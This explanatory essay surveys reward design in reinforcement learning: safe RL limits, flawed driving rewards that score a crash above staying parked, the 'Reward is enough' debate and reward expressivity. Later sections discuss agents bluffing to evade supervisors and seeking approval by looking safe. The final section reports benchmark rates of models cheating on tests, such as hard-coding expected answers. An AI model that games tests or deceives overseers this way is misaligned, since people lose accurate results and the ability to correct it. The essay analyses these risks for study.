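This is a good argument against treating survey weights as final. It is less helpful to an exchange that has to choose between two patients today, because refusing to set weights would leave the decision to the software. Freedman and colleagues already want wider consultation, so the disagreement is partly about its purpose. They would use it mainly to find better weights, while Dobbe and colleagues regard continuing deliberation as a goal of AI safety in itself.

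### Learning under a safety limit

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must also respect limits on harm or risk. The usual approach gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step. The agent then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] subject to E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ c

R is the reward at each step, C is the cost, and E means the expected value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The designer chooses the limit c.

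Suppose a warehouse robot has two policies. The fast one makes 50 deliveries per shift with an average of 0.3 collisions, and the slow one makes 40 deliveries with 0.05 collisions. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per shift, the robot must choose the slow policy. If the designer instead gives one point per delivery and subtracts 20 per collision, the fast policy scores higher, with 50 − 6 = 44 points against 40 − 1 = 39. A large enough penalty would reverse the order, but the designer would have to guess its size.

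*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended the constrained problem to several agents that learn together. It seems to have appeared in AIJ in 2023 under a different title. The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent can meet its own limits and still cause problems for the others. For example, a car that runs a red light may disrupt traffic and create a hazard for other drivers a moment later.

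Gu and colleagues deal with this by keeping each policy change small. They prove that an agent's expected cost after an update is no higher than the sum of its previous expected cost, the estimated effect of its own change, and an allowance that grows with the total change in all the agents' policies. The agents update one at a time, in random order. Each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made and looks for a change that raises the shared reward while keeping this sum below its cost limit. In theory, the reward never falls from one round to the next and the agents always stay within their limits.

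The exact calculation is impractical for neural networks, so the researchers built two approximate versions. MACPO is designed to enforce the limits directly at each update, and it takes a step that lowers the cost if it overshoots. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost and raises the penalty when the cost exceeds the limit, so the designer does not have to guess how large the penalty should be.

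Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots that had to avoid dangerous areas. In most of the tasks, the "agents" were separate controllers for different parts of one robot's body, such as the legs of a four-legged "ant". In another, they controlled two robotic arms that had to fit a peg into a hole. Over five runs per task, both methods brought the penalties for unsafe behavior to zero or nearly zero, while three methods trained without safety limits often exceeded those limits. Neither method earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, the best of the three, although both often earned more than the weakest.

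The theoretical guarantee does not fully hold for the practical versions. According to *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, sampling errors and approximations prevent MACPO from guaranteeing safety on every run. Even a perfect solution would limit only the average cost, and it would not address harms that the designer left out of the cost function.

### Reward functions that prefer a crash

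Reward misspecification happens when a reward function gives a high score to behaviour that its designer does not want. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this problem in 19 published papers on self-driving cars that learn by reinforcement. Their study, too, seems to have appeared in AIJ in 2023. They examined ten of the papers closely and developed eight "sanity checks" that a designer can mostly apply without training a system. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw:

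- The function rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of results, and nothing ensures that this is harmless.
- It prefers an outcome that people agree is worse.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- A trained system can exploit a loophole, such as driving in circles to keep collecting rewards for progress.

The other four are warning signs. The function may leave out something important or count the same thing twice. The designers may have adjusted it by trial and error until the system behaved well, or they may not have described the task fully.

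For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how the comparison can go wrong:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms penalise driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. Suppose a car crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre route and stops with the maximum damage. It gains 500 points for progress and loses 0.00002 for the damage, and the changes in speed cancel out. The parked car gets no points. The crash therefore scores almost exactly 500 points higher, and 0.02 millimetres of progress makes up for the damage.

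Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. The remaining two scored the parked car higher but failed the third check, which measures how often a car could crash before the function would score driving below staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

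These were research systems in simulators, so the results do not show that cars on the road had the same flaws. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function rewarded a way of driving instead of its results. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error. This can hide a bad reward function, because the designers stop when one learning system behaves acceptably, and a better one might later learn to crash because crashing earns more reward.

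One possible defence of a small collision penalty is that a severe one would teach a system that is still learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives reasonably well, or using a small penalty early in training and gradually raising it to its proper value. The final reward function would then still express how bad a crash is.

Designers of reward functions for self-driving cars also have to combine safety, speed, comfort, legality and the interests of other road users into one number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers in this field still give too little attention to reward design, including how to resolve conflicts between these objectives.

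## From 2021: "Reward is enough" and the debate over it

The driving study examined whether a reward function matches what its designers want. In May 2021 AIJ published *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues, which instead considers how much intelligence an agent would develop simply by maximising a reward. The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, as serving an agent's goal of maximising reward in its environment. This explanation applies to animals as much as to machines, and it does not depend on how the agent became good at maximising reward.

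"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward would, in a rich enough environment, become generally intelligent in practice. Someone could accept the paper's hypothesis but reject this conjecture, perhaps because they think trial and error would take far too long.

All four authors worked at DeepMind, which had built its best-known game-playing programs with reinforcement learning, so they were defending their own approach. Three of them had written AIJ's 1999 paper on options.

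### Squirrels, Go and pebbles

"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is having enough to eat. To keep hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where its stores are. This single goal therefore requires many abilities and explains why the squirrel has each of them.

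"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as its main evidence from AI. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The program learned all these parts of the game together and discovered new openings. The same method worked for chess and shogi.

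Go is a very simple environment compared with the natural world, so Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent in a richer environment that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. They conclude that the choice of reward may not matter much for producing intelligence, because many different goals require similar abilities in a complex world.

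The 2021 hypothesis is about which abilities result from maximising a reward. It differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. So a robot rewarded for collecting pebbles could become very clever even if no reward could express the goal of being a good friend.

Silver and colleagues don't guarantee sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to learn. They accept that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that in some artificial environments learning will fail. This is a large concession, because an agent that needed a billion years of experience would be no use as a route to general intelligence.

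### Is the claim too vague to test?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also thinks it is circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward. It is then no surprise that maximising reward produces intelligence. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

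"Reward is enough" contains a partial answer. It accepts that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence. It argues that its hypothesis is much stronger, because it predicts that abilities will arise without being rewarded one by one. That prediction could have turned out false, but AlphaZero, for example, learned good openings without being given points for them.

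But the hypothesis is hard to refute. If an agent earns plenty of reward without learning language, a defender can reply that its environment did not demand language. If it earns little reward, the defender can say that the agent was not good enough, since the paper allows for algorithms not yet discovered. The conjecture is easier to test, because it predicts what will happen when someone puts a strong learner in a complex environment.

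Roitblat has a better objection to the AlphaZero example. DeepMind gave the program the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching them. Reward helped it choose among moves, but people had already turned Go into a problem of choosing moves. He argues that a general intelligence would have to formulate its own problems, and that reinforcement learning only selects from options that something else has supplied. Silver and colleagues accept that agents may need innate knowledge, as a newborn gazelle does when it meets a lion. They expect learning to matter more as environments become richer, but AlphaZero's success does not show how much a designer could leave out.

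### Several objectives in one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, published in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. They accept that maximising a single number could produce some abilities, including imitation and the basic use of language. But they object that animals and useful machines have several conflicting objectives, and that one number cannot always represent the right balance between them. They would give an agent a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective.

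Suppose a household robot has to cook and clean every evening, and its owner cares only about whichever job it does worse. A good dinner in a filthy kitchen is a failure, and so is a spotless kitchen with no dinner. The robot has three policies:

| Policy | Cooking | Cleaning | Equal weighting | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cook | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only clean | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

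The owner prefers the third policy, but no linear weighting of the two scores gives it the highest total. If cooking has weight w and cleaning has weight 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more.

No linear weighting works here, but a scalar reward still can. The owner could give the robot a single reward at the end of the evening, equal to the lower of its two scores. The policies would then get 0, 0 and 4, and the robot would learn to do some of each. Something has to keep track of both scores during the evening, but the reward is still one number.

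The argument works better when the owner cares about averages over many evenings. Skalse and Abate (2024) study such objectives in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They compare policies by the expected total for each objective, and prove that a scalar reward on the same states and actions can reproduce the full ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a linear weighting of the objectives. In the household example, a robot that tosses a coin each evening between cooking and cleaning averages 5 on both. If the owner judges by the lower average, the coin toss beats doing some of each, even though every evening is a failure. No scalar reward can rank the coin toss above both of the policies it mixes, because its expected reward is always halfway between theirs.

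This probably matters most for fairness. If two patients need the same kidney, many people would prefer a lottery to simply choosing either patient. A scalar reward that depends only on who gets the kidney cannot express that preference.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change and can explain which objective it gave up for another. These are good reasons to use vector rewards in a machine that people have to supervise. They are weaker evidence against the 2021 hypothesis that scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence.

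### When one number is enough

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that an ordinary, or Markov, reward function cannot express. Such a function depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. The colleagues included Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote "Reward is enough".

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, in each of two states. The task is to choose differently in the two states, so AB and BA are acceptable while AA and BB are not. A Markov reward values each choice regardless of the other, so AB and BA together contain the same rewards as AA and BB together. AB and BA therefore cannot both be better than AA and BB. Similarly, no Markov reward on a grid can express "always move in the same direction" if the agent's state is only its position.

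Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of these sets. They also found an efficient algorithm for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists. Adding the agent's earlier choice to its description of the current state is a simple fix for the example above.

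Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
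- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** an event at the start of a history can reduce how much the rest matters by a fixed factor, but cannot reverse which continuation is better.

When all five hold, the value of a history that starts with event t and continues with h is

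u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first four axioms alone are enough for a scalar reward that may depend on the whole history. The AB task breaks only the fifth, so a reward with memory can express it.

Safe reinforcement learning with a limit on average harm can violate independence. The warehouse robot from the previous section has a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift, so the slow policy is better than the fast one, which averages 0.3. If the robot has an 80 per cent chance of staying parked for the whole shift under either policy, the fast policy averages 0.06 collisions and 10 deliveries, and the slow one 0.01 collisions and 8 deliveries. Both are then within the limit and the fast policy is better, a reversal that a scalar reward cannot produce.

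Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose a robot must put avoiding injury strictly before delivering quickly. A fast delivery is then better than a slow one if it adds no risk of injury, but worse if it adds any risk, however small. Continuity requires some level of risk at which the two are equally good, and here there is none.

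A large penalty for injury does not solve this. If a fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 5 and an injury −1,000,000, the robot will accept a risk of injury of up to about one in 200,000 to deliver faster. A bigger penalty reduces the risk it will accept, but not to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a vector of two rewards, compared in order of priority, can represent the rule exactly.

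It is less clear whether anyone should want the exact rule. A robot that gave absolute priority to avoiding injury could not move if doing so added even a one-in-a-trillion risk. People routinely accept small risks for ordinary benefits, so a scalar reward with a severe penalty for injury may often be closer to what they want. Alternatives also have drawbacks. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

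### Which reward would be safe?

The pebble collector closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Vamplew and colleagues point out that Silver and colleagues present this scenario as a success, while safety researchers use it as a warning, and are worried that a paper calling for the development of artificial general intelligence does not acknowledge the danger or suggest a suitable reward.

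This objection becomes stronger if the hypothesis is true. If almost any reward can produce intelligence in a complex world, an agent with a badly chosen reward could still become intelligent enough to do harm. Silver and colleagues also expect agents to develop abilities such as bluffing and influencing other agents, which would help a machine evade its supervisors. They mention that people can supply rewards through feedback but do not discuss what an agent might do to obtain good feedback.

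Vector rewards would help only partly. They make it easier to score safety separately, but someone still has to think of each harm and measure it. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) questions the assumption that an agent trained with reward will come to want reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to pick up the rubbish, which is likely to concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button affects its training, but it will not necessarily want to press the button, because it has learned to put rubbish away. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but people do not spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible.

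On this view, the pebble collector might end up wanting pebbles, trips to the beach, or something else that regularly accompanied its reward. This is not obviously safer, since an agent that wants pebbles may still quarry everything in reach. But it means designers cannot predict an agent's goal from its reward function alone. They also have to consider which behaviour the reward will strengthen during training.

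According to a note added in 2023, Turner's essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned more reward. AlphaZero, by contrast, searches through future moves for a win. Turner had also not analysed language models, which are trained on a good deal of text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. That later training could strengthen existing reasoning about reward, so the story of the robot and the button fits them less well.

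### Language models and the "era of experience"

Today's leading language models learn first by predicting text and only then by reinforcement learning. Much of their knowledge and skill with language comes from prediction, before any reward for completing tasks, which is awkward for the hypothesis. A defender could reply that these abilities later help the models earn reward, or that the text records the behaviour of people who were pursuing their own rewards. Both replies make the hypothesis even harder to test.

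The conjecture is that reinforcement learning in a rich environment would be enough, not that it is the only way, so the success of text-first training does not refute it. That success does not confirm it either, because these models did not have to learn about the world from reward alone. Silver and colleagues predicted that learning from a fixed set of data would mostly solve problems whose solutions the data already largely contained. The widespread use of reinforcement learning after text training somewhat supports the idea that experience adds something.

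Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, have since developed that idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They credit human data with making language models remarkably general, but predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They propose basing rewards on measurable results in the world and using feedback from users to adjust which results count. A fitness assistant's reward, for example, might draw on its user's heart rate and sleep. They also suggest that people could correct a bad reward function as problems appear, for example before a system built to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources.

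This at least addresses the question the 2021 paper left out, but it assumes that people will notice the problem in time and that the agent will let them correct it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (2025). He agrees that reinforcement learning agents may well be the future of powerful AI, but argues that Silver and Sutton have no adequate plan for making such agents care about people. An agent that is rewarded for approval has a reason to look safe even if it isn't. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an undated essay on a personal blog, adds that misleading feedback can make a reward function worse, and that continued learning can make a system better at pursuing a flawed goal.

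Both men have since moved further from language models. Sutton predicted in a talk that people will one day see them as a "momentary fixation of the world", as NUS News reports in *Experience beats knowledge*. Silver has founded a London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Huang and Lin give that description in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces their firm's investment in the company. If the laboratory builds such a system, it will test the conjecture much more directly than any language model does.

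### What cheating by models shows

In recent tests, models often found ways to appear successful without doing the task as intended. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in its "Frontier Hazard Tracker". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

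The results support the worry about reward misspecification, since a model that cheats passes the test without doing what the person who set it wanted. They do not show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, which would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without particular rewards. The large differences between models, including two from the same company, suggest that current training methods do not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

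The results also do not show that the models want reward. A coding agent that writes the expected answers into its program might be trying to raise its score, but it might just as well be trying to finish the task or repeating a habit that training strengthened. Turner's argument is compatible with the last two explanations. A better test would let a model choose between completing a task without reward and receiving the reward without completing the task.
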